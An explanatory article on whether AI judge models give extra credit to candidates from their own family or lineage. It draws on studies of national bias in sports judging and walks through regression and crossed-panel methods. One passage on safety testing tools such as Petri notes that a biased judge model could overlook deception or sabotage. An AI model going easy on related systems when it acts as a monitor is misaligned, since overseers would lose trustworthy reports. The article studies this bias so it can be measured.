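# In-group favouritism when AI models grade other AI systems

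## AI judges and the ways they can be related to what they grade

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers written by language models, which are called its candidates. In-group favouritism is extra credit that a judge gives a candidate because the two are related, for instance because one company made both or because one was trained on the other's output. The extra credit counts as favouritism only if it remains after accounting for real differences in quality. This matters in practice because a few companies supply many of the judges and candidates.

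### What a judge receives and returns

The method took shape in 2023, when chatbots had become good at open-ended requests, whose answers no simple program could mark. Human raters were slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used language models instead. The judge received a prompt containing instructions, a user's question and one or two answers. When scoring, it saw one answer and wrote a short explanation, followed by a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it saw two answers, labelled A and B, and ended with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The instructions were to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and helpfulness, and to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

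The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing every pair soon takes a lot of computation. Scoring each answer separately takes less, but scores are less sensitive to small differences between answers and are likely to shift more when one judge replaces another. Where a correct solution exists, the prompt can include it. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also included a solution GPT-4 had produced beforehand.

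Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026, on the question set that Zheng and colleagues built. Raw agreement with the human labels ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, low enough that the judges could still have a substantial systematic bias.

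### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a test called GDPval-AA in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Candidates complete 220 professional tasks and hand in files such as documents and spreadsheets. For each comparison, the company hides the candidates' names, randomly labels the two submissions A and B, and draws one of three judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In another of its tests, AA-Briefcase, a judge also marks submissions against a rubric, a list of requirements that each get a pass or a fail. There the company uses a panel of three judges, which it says is to reduce bias toward submissions from the same model or family as the judge.

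Developers also use AI judges' verdicts to train new models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) lists selecting preference data among the current uses of AI judges. Preference data are pairs of answers with one marked as better, and developers use them to train a model to write more like the better answers. A judge that favours its relatives could therefore make other models write more like those relatives.

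In safety testing, favouritism would mean that a judge overlooks misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model acts out a scenario with the model under test and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Two auditors each ran 181 scenarios with every tested model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all of these transcripts, which gave 1,086 scores per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the tested models, so each graded itself. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

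### Degrees of relation

A judge is most closely related to what it grades when it wrote the answer itself. Giving its own answer extra credit is called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats the older term "self-enhancement bias" as a synonym.

A more distant relationship is lineage, or descent through training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "inheritance" for cases where a developer makes one model by training another model further, or by training a new model on text the other wrote. Either model may judge the other. In the paper's experiments, a student model learns from answers written by a generator model, and the judge is either the generator or one of its relatives. Lineage is hard for outsiders to identify because most developers do not disclose their training data.

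A model family is a line of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen or Llama, in several sizes and versions. According to Li and colleagues, models in a family typically share an architecture and much of their initial training text, which would give them similar preferences. Same-family preference is a judge's favouritism towards other models in its family. A developer may also have several families. OpenAI, for example, makes both GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B. Outsiders often do not know how much a developer's families have in common.

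The loosest relation is a shared main language or country of origin. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, for example, come from different Chinese companies, but developers in the same country may draw on more of the same text and on raters with similar tastes. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared pools of American and Chinese human raters with six AI judges that read both images and text, and found that the judges' tastes were slightly closer to those of raters from their own country. This doesn't show whether judges also favour candidates from their own country.

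Evidence about one degree of relatedness does not necessarily apply to the next. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found a family-level pattern that fits shared family preferences. But its calculation included judges' verdicts on their own answers, so self-preference alone might explain the pattern.

### Why a high score for a relative proves little

If an AI judge gives 8 out of 10 to an answer from a model in its own family and 6 to an answer from an unrelated model, the judge may be biased, or the first answer may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem for judges that compare their own text with another model's, because the verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge favoured its own text or wrote the better one.

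One way to test for favouritism is to have a related judge and an unrelated judge grade the same answer. If the related judge gives it 8 and the unrelated judge gives it 6, the quality of the answer can't explain the gap, but the related judge's leniency may, since some judges score every answer high. Researchers therefore also need to know how the related judge scores answers from unrelated models. A crossed design, in which every judge grades every candidate on the same tasks, lets them subtract both the candidate's strength and the judge's leniency.

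That subtraction does not remove the effect of a shared idea of what a good answer is. Two models that learned from similar text may both favour long answers with headings, and the one acting as judge would then give the same credit to an unrelated model that wrote that way. Li and colleagues count such credit as bias when it rests on spurious features, meaning style, format or wording that the judge is predisposed to favour. They also require the unrelated judge used for comparison to be about as good at assessing quality, because otherwise the related judge might be detecting real merit that the other one missed. To distinguish bias from merit, researchers need a reference score, a measure of quality from outside the judges under test, such as human ratings or a known correct answer. Even this does not always settle the question, because human raters have preferences of their own.

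Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They looked for it in answers from six models to 80 questions, comparing each model's win rate under each AI judge with its win rate under human experts. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Because they had little data and the differences were small, the researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They added that a controlled experiment would be hard, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality too.

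The later study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer received from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first, and the gap persisted after the study accounted for answer order and scoring generosity. Better answers and leniency are therefore poor explanations for the gap. It could still come from models using the same standard to write and to judge, since a model that writes what it takes to be the best medical answer will naturally rank that answer well.

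### Position bias and judging in both orders

In pairwise comparisons, many judges also favour the answer in a particular position, regardless of who wrote it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers swapped the assistants' names, so part of its bias was toward the label "Assistant A". Such similar pairs are a severe test, because position bias is strongest when the answers differ little in quality, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

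The problem has shrunk in some newer models and persists in others. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far answer A's share of wins was from one half. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it.

| Judge | Released | Distance from one half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |
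| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 |

Models from the same family can evidently differ widely in position bias, as the two Gemini models do. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks nearly neutral here, but *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of text summaries, found 908 cases in which swapping the order changed that model's verdict. In 794 of them, it picked whichever summary came second both times. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts but had the worst position bias of all 21 judges.

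When a judge sees the same two answers in both orders, position bias can make it reverse its verdict more than half the time, but random inconsistency alone cannot. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* on each showing, whatever the order, the two showings produce different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. If the judge instead ignores content and picks the first answer shown with probability *q*, the winners differ with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is above one half unless *q* is 0.5. Awuni and colleagues used four open-weight model families from 2024 as judges and found reversals in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. If Gemma 2 judged by position alone, that rate would mean it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

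If a model related to the judge appears first more often than its rivals, position bias will look like favouritism. Zheng and colleagues proposed showing every pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, with anything else a tie. They also suggested assigning positions at random, as GDPval-AA does, which requires fewer judgments and evens out the bias over many comparisons. The first method hides any real favouritism in pairs where the verdict flips, because it counts them as ties. Awuni and colleagues found that their measure of family preference roughly tripled when they kept only the pairs with a stable winner. They do not offer the larger figure as a correction, because more consistent judges contribute more of those pairs.

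### Statistical tools

Studies of biased judging, human or artificial, rely on a small set of measures.

- A candidate's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Zheng and colleagues averaged it over all opponents. Studies differ in whether they drop ties or count each as half a win.
- *Bradley–Terry strength* turns many pairwise results into one number per candidate. If two candidates have strengths *s* and *t*, the model sets the chance that the first beats the second at *s* / (*s* + *t*), so a candidate of strength 2 should beat one of strength 1 two times in three. The model dates from 1952, and, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, statisticians can add a term for the order of the answers.
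- A *fixed effect* is a separate constant that a statistical model estimates for each judge, candidate or type of task. With one for each judge, for example, a generous judge's high scores no longer distort the comparison between candidates.
- A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate. A method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval for a judge's extra credit excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.
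- A *permutation test* asks how often luck would produce a result as large as the real one. Researchers shuffle the judges' labels at random, recompute the result and repeat; Awuni and colleagues used 5,000 shuffles. If hardly any shuffle matches the real figure, the link between judge and candidate is probably not an accident.
- *Rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order. Li and colleagues cite a value of 0.967 between Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions with an AI judge, and the public votes on the website LMArena. Such a high value can coexist with favouritism, because moving one family up a place or two in a long list barely changes it.

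## What studies of sports judges and their compatriots measured

In sports such as figure skating, gymnastics and ski jumping, a panel of judges from several countries scores each performance. Some of the athletes are compatriots of a judge, and nobody knows exactly how good each performance was. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviews the research and distinguishes several forms of bias. Judges may mark compatriots up, mark their compatriots' rivals down, trade votes with judges from other countries, or adjust their own scores because they expect a colleague to be biased. Most studies measure whether judges mark compatriots up.

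### How a panel cancels out quality

Suppose five judges score a skier's run on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge from the skier's country gives it 88, and the other four give it 84, 85, 85 and 86, an average of 85. The compatriot judge is therefore 3 points above the others' average. Because all five judges saw the same run, its quality affects their scores equally and cancels out when the average is subtracted from the compatriot's score.

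The average must exclude the compatriot judge's own score. The mean of all five scores is 85.6, only 2.4 points below the compatriot's 88, because the 88 raises the mean. On a panel of five, including the compatriot's score always shrinks the gap by a fifth.

The 3 points may still reflect leniency. If the same judge scores foreign skiers 1 point above the rest of the panel on average, only 2 points remain as a possible bonus for nationality. Even those 2 could be chance, because judges often differ by that much over a single run. Researchers therefore pool thousands of performances and estimate everything together in a regression:

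score = performance effect + judge effect + *b* × (same country) + error

The first two terms are fixed effects. The performance effect removes whatever is the same for all the judges who watched, such as the athlete's ability, the difficulty of the routine or a fall. The judge effect removes each judge's leniency. "Same country" equals 1 when the judge and the athlete are compatriots and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the average bonus, in points, that judges give compatriots. The error is the remaining variation, such as the difference in scores when one judge misses a mistake that another sees. To separate *b* from leniency, the data must include judges who scored both compatriots and foreigners.

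Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, fitted this regression to 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks down a long channel of snow. The regression allowed each judge's leniency to change from season to season. Between 2013 and 2018, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave the same run. The estimate fell to 0.125, too small to distinguish from zero, after the sport began to drop each panel's highest and lowest scores.

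A cruder check, without regression, is to count how often judges give the highest score. An unbiased judge on a panel of five should do so about 20% of the time. Before the rule change, judges scoring a compatriot did so in 28.1% of men's runs and 27.9% of women's.

### How large the bonus is

Figure skating's governing body, the International Skating Union (ISU), hid which judge gave which mark for more than a decade, until 2016. BuzzFeed News then collected the scores from every major international competition between October 2016 and December 2017. Its *home country preference analysis* (2018) covers 1,632 performances by senior skaters. For each performance, it calculates the gap between a judge's score and the mean of the other judges' scores, then subtracts that judge's average gap over all skaters. It does this separately for short and free programmes because scores vary more in free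 programmes.

The remaining gap averaged +3.088 points in the 1,305 cases where judge and skater shared a country and −0.301 in the 13,375 cases where they did not, a home-country bonus of 3.4 points. Among the seven countries with at least 50 shared-country cases, the bonus ranged from 2.36 points for Japanese judges to 4.59 for Chinese judges.

The 3.4 points from one judge are small next to final scores, which ran from the 40s to above 220 at the previous Olympics, but they can still decide a place. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* gives the example of the Russian skater Sergei Voronov, who finished fourth at a 2016 competition, 0.20 points ahead of Boyang Jin of China. If the Russian judge's marks had equalled the average of the other judges' marks, Voronov would have finished behind Jin.

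Points from different sports are not comparable, so researchers often divide the compatriot bonus by the standard deviation of the scores that different judges give the same performance. This shows how large the bonus is relative to ordinary disagreement between judges. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites his earlier estimate of 0.45 for figure skating in the two seasons up to the 2002 Olympics. He notes that a bias of that size can be detected reliably in as few as 20 to 25 performances.

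Gymnastics needs a further adjustment, because judges agree more closely about the best routines. In the men's artistic events, the standard deviation of judges' errors falls from 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 to 0.09 for one worth 9.5. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, therefore divided each judge's error by the standard deviation for routines of that quality. They also compared each judge's score with the panel's median, which a single biased judge can hardly change.

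| Sport | Seasons | Bonus, in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure skating | 2000–2002 | 0.45 | Zitzewitz |
| Men's artistic gymnastics | 2013–2016 | 0.43 | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Rhythmic gymnastics | 2013–2016 | 0.34 | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Women's artistic gymnastics | 2013–2016 | 0.28 | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Aerobic gymnastics | 2013–2016 | 0.25 | Heiniger and Mercier |
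| Freeski halfpipe, women | 2013–2018 | 0.17 | Krumer and colleagues |
| Freeski halfpipe, men | 2013–2018 | 0.16 | Krumer and colleagues |
| Acrobatic gymnastics | 2013–2016 | 0.04 | Heiniger and Mercier |
| Trampoline | 2013–2016 | −0.05 | Heiniger and Mercier |

The last two figures are indistinguishable from zero, so favouritism is common in judged sports but not universal. It also tends to grow with the stakes. For the top eight finalists in men's artistic gymnastics, the bonus was 0.68, equivalent to between 0.06 and 0.15 points. In men's freeski, it was 0.635 points in finals and 0.214 in qualifying rounds. Heiniger and Mercier also tested whether judges marked down their compatriots' closest rivals, and found almost no effect.

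### Monitoring individual judges

The same average bonus can come from slight bias in most judges or strong bias in a few, so BuzzFeed News ran a permutation test on each judge, randomly shuffling which gaps belonged to compatriots a million times. For 27 of more than 200 judges, chance would produce a home-country bonus as large as the real one less than once in 100,000 tries. Sixteen of the 27 were among the 48 judges chosen for the 2018 Winter Olympics. The test can miss a biased judge who scored only a few compatriots.

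The International Skating Union (ISU) had its own check, which flagged any score too far from the panel's average for that performance. BuzzFeed News rebuilt it from public documents and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of the scores for technical elements. Because the check treated each performance separately, it could not catch a judge who scored compatriots slightly higher at every competition. The ISU did suspend two Chinese judges over the 2018 Olympics. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, concluded that both were biased but that other judges were more biased.

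The international gymnastics federation monitors its judges with software called the Judge Evaluation Program. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, describe the "marking score" at its centre. For a routine with median score *c*, a judge who gives *s* has a scaled error of

*m* = (*s* − *c*) / σ(*c*)

where σ(*c*) is the standard deviation of judges' errors for routines of that quality. A judge who is 0.2 points too generous in men's artistic gymnastics has a scaled error of about 0.6 on a routine worth 7.0 and 2.2 on one worth 9.5. The marking score is the square root of the average of *m*² over all the routines the judge scored. A perfect judge gets 0, and a judge whose errors always equal the standard deviation gets 1.

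The federation uses the results to choose judges for the most important competitions and to find those who need retraining. Squaring removes the direction of each error, so a poor marking score can result from either carelessness or favouritism. To detect favouritism, an analyst has to compare a judge's errors for compatriots with the same judge's errors for foreigners. Heiniger and Mercier did this and found a few judges whose bonus for compatriots was two or three times the usual error. They thought bonuses this large were unlikely to be due to chance or unconscious bias.

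Mercier and Heiniger also tested the federation's "reference judges", whom it handpicks and whose marks carry extra weight. As a group they were no more accurate than ordinary panel judges, and the researchers recommended ending their special status.

### When the other judges react

All of these calculations use the rest of the panel as a neutral baseline. But in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that the other judges may respond to a colleague's bias, and that they did this in opposite ways in two sports.

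In figure skating, the other judges reinforced the compatriot judge's favouritism. They gave a skater higher marks when a compatriot was on the panel than they gave the same skater when none was. Only 25–30% of the total benefit came from the compatriot judge, and the rest came from the others. Zitzewitz interpreted this as vote trading. He tried every way of sorting the ten most active countries into two blocs, and the best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither.

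The usual comparison, between the compatriot judge's score and the other judges' scores, understates the athlete's advantage when the other judges also inflate their scores. Suppose that on a panel of eight, the compatriot adds 3 points and each of the other seven adds 1, which is roughly the ratio Zitzewitz found. The panel's average rises by 10/8, or 1.25 points. But the compatriot's score is only 2 points above the others, so an analyst who assumed the others were neutral would calculate a rise of 2/8, or 0.25 points, which is a fifth of the true advantage.

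In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) reports that when a judge favoured a jumper from their own country, the other four judges each lowered that jumper's score very slightly, and the jumper ended up no better off. The gap between the compatriot judge's score and the others' therefore overstates the jumper's advantage. Zitzewitz links the contrast with skating to how each sport appointed judges. The international ski federation chose the Olympic judges itself and tended to pick the least biased, whereas national skating federations chose their own and tended to pick the most biased.

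Later evidence supports the compatriot bonus in ski jumping but not the offsetting by other judges. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, studied all World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competitions from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. According to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*, the data covered 76,775 evaluations in 203 competitions. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges did, which is a large gap given that the standard deviation between judges on a single jump is 0.3. Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no such bias. The researchers found that the other judges' scores did not change significantly when a jumper's compatriot was on the panel. The offsetting may have stopped by then, or it may be too slight to detect consistently.

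### Measuring favouritism when the marks are anonymous

At the 2002 Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French ice-dance couple, though she later took this back. The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge gave which mark, arguing that judges could then break a corrupt deal without anyone knowing. The change also made it impossible to compare the mark from a skater's compatriot with the other judges' marks.

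Zitzewitz got around this by comparing panels instead of judges. His 2012 paper uses the average score that the whole panel gave and asks whether the same skater did better when a compatriot was on it:

panel's score = skater effect + round effect + *b* × (compatriot on the panel) + error

The skater effect controls for the skater's usual quality, and the round effect controls for the panel's leniency in that part of the competition, such as the men's short programme. If a skater scores 2 points above the rest of the field with a compatriot on the panel and 1.4 points above it without one, the estimated effect of the compatriot's presence is 0.6 points. This figure includes the compatriot's own bonus and any change in the other judges' marks, which the method cannot separate.

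This comparison is no longer between scores for the same performance, so it works only if skaters do not perform better when a compatriot is judging. They might, because host countries get more places on the panel and athletes may do better at home. Controlling for the event's location lowered the estimates by only about 10%. Zitzewitz also found the advantage only in the marks that depend on the judges' opinions. Where judges have little discretion, a compatriot on the panel made no detectable difference, either to a programme's base value, which a formula sets according to its difficulty, or to deductions for obvious faults such as falls.

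The estimated advantage was 0.053 points before the reform and 0.064 under anonymous marking, out of a combined maximum of 12. The increase of about 20% was not statistically significant, and neither figure was significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence.

The ISU then introduced a more detailed scoring system. In 15,159 performances under that system, having a compatriot on the panel raised a skater's score by an estimated 0.612 points, which is clearly above zero. In standard deviations of the scores between skaters in a round, the advantage was 0.043 before the reform and 0.051 under the new system. These estimates are too uncertain to show that anonymity made favouritism worse, but there is no sign that it reduced it.

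Some competitions changed the panel between rounds, which allows a stricter test because the same skater faced two panels at one event. This test gave an estimate of 0.434 points with a standard error of 0.600, so the true effect could easily be zero. Athletes perform too rarely for the test to be precise.

### Loyalty or a shared style

A judge can favour compatriots without feeling any loyalty to them. Judges and athletes often come through the same national federation, and a judge who has absorbed one country's idea of good skating may sincerely prefer it. BuzzFeed News mentions this possibility as well as familiarity, since judges often watch their country's skaters grow up. The regression cannot rule out shared taste, because *b* includes any taste that one judge shares with the athlete.

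Some findings suggest shared taste. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, found that ski jumping judges also favoured foreign jumpers from culturally similar countries. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, cites an older study that found a correlation between the scores of East and West German skating judges, although their governments were on opposite sides of the Cold War.

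Braeunig compared two sports at the 2022 Olympics to test whether shared upbringing causes judges to favour compatriots. Figure skaters and their judges spend years in national clubs and federations, while snowboarders learn from one another internationally, so the bias should be larger in skating if upbringing causes it. Across 25,164 scores, the bonus for compatriots was 0.12 standard deviations in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding.

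The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because Braeunig divided the bias by the spread of all scores, which includes the differences between good and bad performances. In snowboarding that spread is about 28 points out of 100, so almost any bias looks tiny. The snowboarding bonus was 0.36 points, nearly the same as the 0.365 points that Krumer and colleagues found in freeski halfpipe, where it was about a sixth of the usual disagreement between judges. Only eight judges scored the snowboarding events, and the sports also differ in who appoints the judges and how complicated the scoring is. Braeunig acknowledges that such differences prevent a firm conclusion about the cause.

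The other judges' marks changed with the membership of the panel, which is Zitzewitz's strongest evidence that shared taste is not the whole explanation. An Italian judge's taste in skating should not depend on whether a Canadian is also judging. Skaters gained 0.390 points from a compatriot on their own panel, and 0.094 points even when the compatriot judged a different discipline at the same event. These results are evidence of vote trading, but they do not show why the compatriot judge gives extra marks.

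Two further findings help show whether judges favour compatriots out of loyalty or shared taste. The bias was nearly as large in marks for technical execution, such as whether a skater used the correct edge, as in marks for choreography and interpretation, where national tastes should matter more. The bonus for compatriots also grew in some finals, which fits loyalty better than a fixed taste, although style may count for more when all the athletes are technically excellent.

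A more direct test would separate nationality from training. If judges favour compatriots who trained abroad in a foreign style, loyalty is the better explanation, whereas shared style better explains a preference for foreigners who trained in the judge's country. Researchers could also hide athletes' nationalities, but international judges would recognise many of the athletes anyway. Even a clear result would not establish the correct score because, as Zitzewitz points out, a compatriot judge might be offsetting an unfair bias among the other judges.

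### From athletes to answers

The regression can be applied to AI judging with little change, using answers in place of performances and model families in place of countries. Comparing panels with and without a compatriot is useful when a leaderboard publishes only a combined score. Unlike sports judges, AI judges usually see no names and have no careers at stake, so loyalty and pressure from a federation are less likely explanations for favouritism than shared style. Researchers can also have AI judges grade every answer twice, which sports federations cannot ask of their judges.

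| In sport | In AI judging | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several judges score one performance | Several AI judges grade one answer | Sports judges see a performance once; AI judges can grade the same answer again, in a different order or with different instructions |
| Judge and athlete share a country | Judge and candidate share a model family | An AI judge may have written the answer itself, and lineage can link models from different families |
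| Few of a judge's scores go to compatriots (about 2–5% in gymnastics) | Every judge can grade every family | Researchers can choose how many related pairs to include |
| Mean of the other judges | Mean of the judges from other families | The other AI judges may have learned from the same text and share the related judge's taste |
| Panels with and without a compatriot | Panels with and without a related judge | A skater has to perform again for a new panel; an answer stays exactly the same |
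| Judges know the athlete and depend on a federation for appointments | Judges usually see unnamed answers and have no career | Favouritism has to come from the text of the answer, unless the prompt reveals its author |
| Judges may trade votes or offset a colleague's bias | Judges usually grade separately | AI judges cannot react to verdicts they do not see |

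## Crossed panels in which every AI judge grades every family

Researchers studying sports judges have to use the panels that competitions produced. With AI judges, they can use a crossed design, in which every judge grades every candidate. The average verdicts form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. If each family supplies one judge and one candidate, and the rows and columns list the families in the same order, the diagonal shows how each judge graded the candidate from its own family.

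### Splitting each cell into four parts

Each cell is the sum of four parts:

score(*j*, *c*) = μ + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

Here μ is the mean of the whole table, *a*(*j*) is the leniency of judge *j*, and *b*(*c*) is the strength of candidate *c* according to the whole panel. The remainder, γ(*j*, *c*), is the interaction, which is the credit judge *j* gives candidate *c* beyond what leniency and strength predict. The judge effects and the candidate effects each sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero in every row and column. Favouritism would appear as positive interactions on the diagonal.

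Suppose families X, Y and Z each supply one judge and one candidate, and the judges score out of 10.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 7.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Judge Y | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Judge Z | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Candidate's mean | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Comparing the scores within a judge's row mixes favouritism with quality. Judge X gives its own family 7.4 and the other two an average of 5.3, a gap of 2.1. The gap is 0.6 for judge Y and −0.9 for judge Z. Judge X therefore looks heavily biased towards its own family, and judge Z looks biased against its own, but all three judges rank candidate X first and candidate Z last.

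Comparing the judges within a candidate's column removes the effect of quality, because the candidate stays the same. Candidate X gets 7.4 from its own judge and an average of 6.8 from the other two, a gap of 0.6. The gap is 2.1 for Y and −0.9 for Z. Judge Y appears to favour its own candidate most only because it scores every candidate high, while judge Z scores every candidate low.

The interaction is what remains of a score after removing both quality and leniency. It equals the score minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. For judge X and candidate X, it is 7.4 − 6.0 − 7.0 + 6.0 = 0.4. The other two diagonal cells also give 0.4, so all three judges favour their own family equally. The same-family lift, the gap between the related judge and the others, is larger than the interaction because the means include the related judge's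 own score. With *n* families, the lift is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the interaction, or 0.6 here.

Leniency can look like favouritism in practice too. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, reports how three judges scored 25 models on a scale from 0 to 1. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave its own answers much more credit than the other judges did. But it was 0.075 more lenient than the panel average, and its interaction with its own answers was −0.009. The other two judges had own-answer interactions of +0.012 and −0.004, well below the largest interaction between an unrelated judge and candidate, 0.058. The benchmark therefore showed no material favouritism.

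A judge can't be lenient overall in pairwise comparisons, because giving one answer a win means giving the other a loss. Every judge's row therefore has the same mean, and the column comparison is enough. The same is true of rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This is probably because Terra is a strict scorer, which affects its scores but not its ranks.

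### The lift in four open-weight families

Awuni and colleagues applied the column comparison in September 2026 to four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used 194 prompts from three public sets of open-ended requests. The four families' answers to each prompt make six pairs, and a judge from each family graded every pair in both orders. This gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. According to the paper, no judge graded its own text.

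The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the two orders, so an answer that won in one order and lost in the other got 0.5. A judge's "support" for a family is the average of these results in the corresponding cell, with 0.5 being an even share.

| Family | Bradley–Terry strength, centred on zero | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Row comparison | Same-family lift (95% interval) |
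|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.190 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.16 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.052 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Gemma 2 | −0.060 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.06 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.182 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.00 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

The row comparison mostly measures which family writes the best answers, since its results correlate at 0.95 with the families' strength. It makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral. The column comparison gives Qwen and Yi the same lift, and its results correlate with strength at −0.24.

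The lift averages 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, across the four families, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.084. Both methods give this average because the candidate effects cancel out, and they differ only in how they divide the total among the families. Judges gave their own family an average support of 0.551 and other families 0.483. Most of that gap comes from judges giving their own family more than an even share of support, and the rest from giving other families less.

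A lift this large was very unlikely to arise by chance in a permutation test that shuffled labels within prompts (*p* = 0.0002). The result is therefore secure for these four families, but it is weaker evidence about families in general because four is a small sample. A coarser test that shuffled the family labels gave *p* = 0.038.

### How well the result holds up

The researchers repeated the analysis in 72 ways, changing how they treated ties, which prompts they used and whether the judges were the larger or smaller models in each family. Every estimate was positive, but they ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, with a median of 0.105, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The estimate from the 62 prompts they had set aside for confirmation was 0.062.

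Removing Qwen as a judge reduced the lift to 0.037, while removing any other judge left it between 0.071 and 0.091. Qwen contributes much of the average lift, but some remains without it. Removing one candidate family at a time gave estimates between 0.063 and 0.102.

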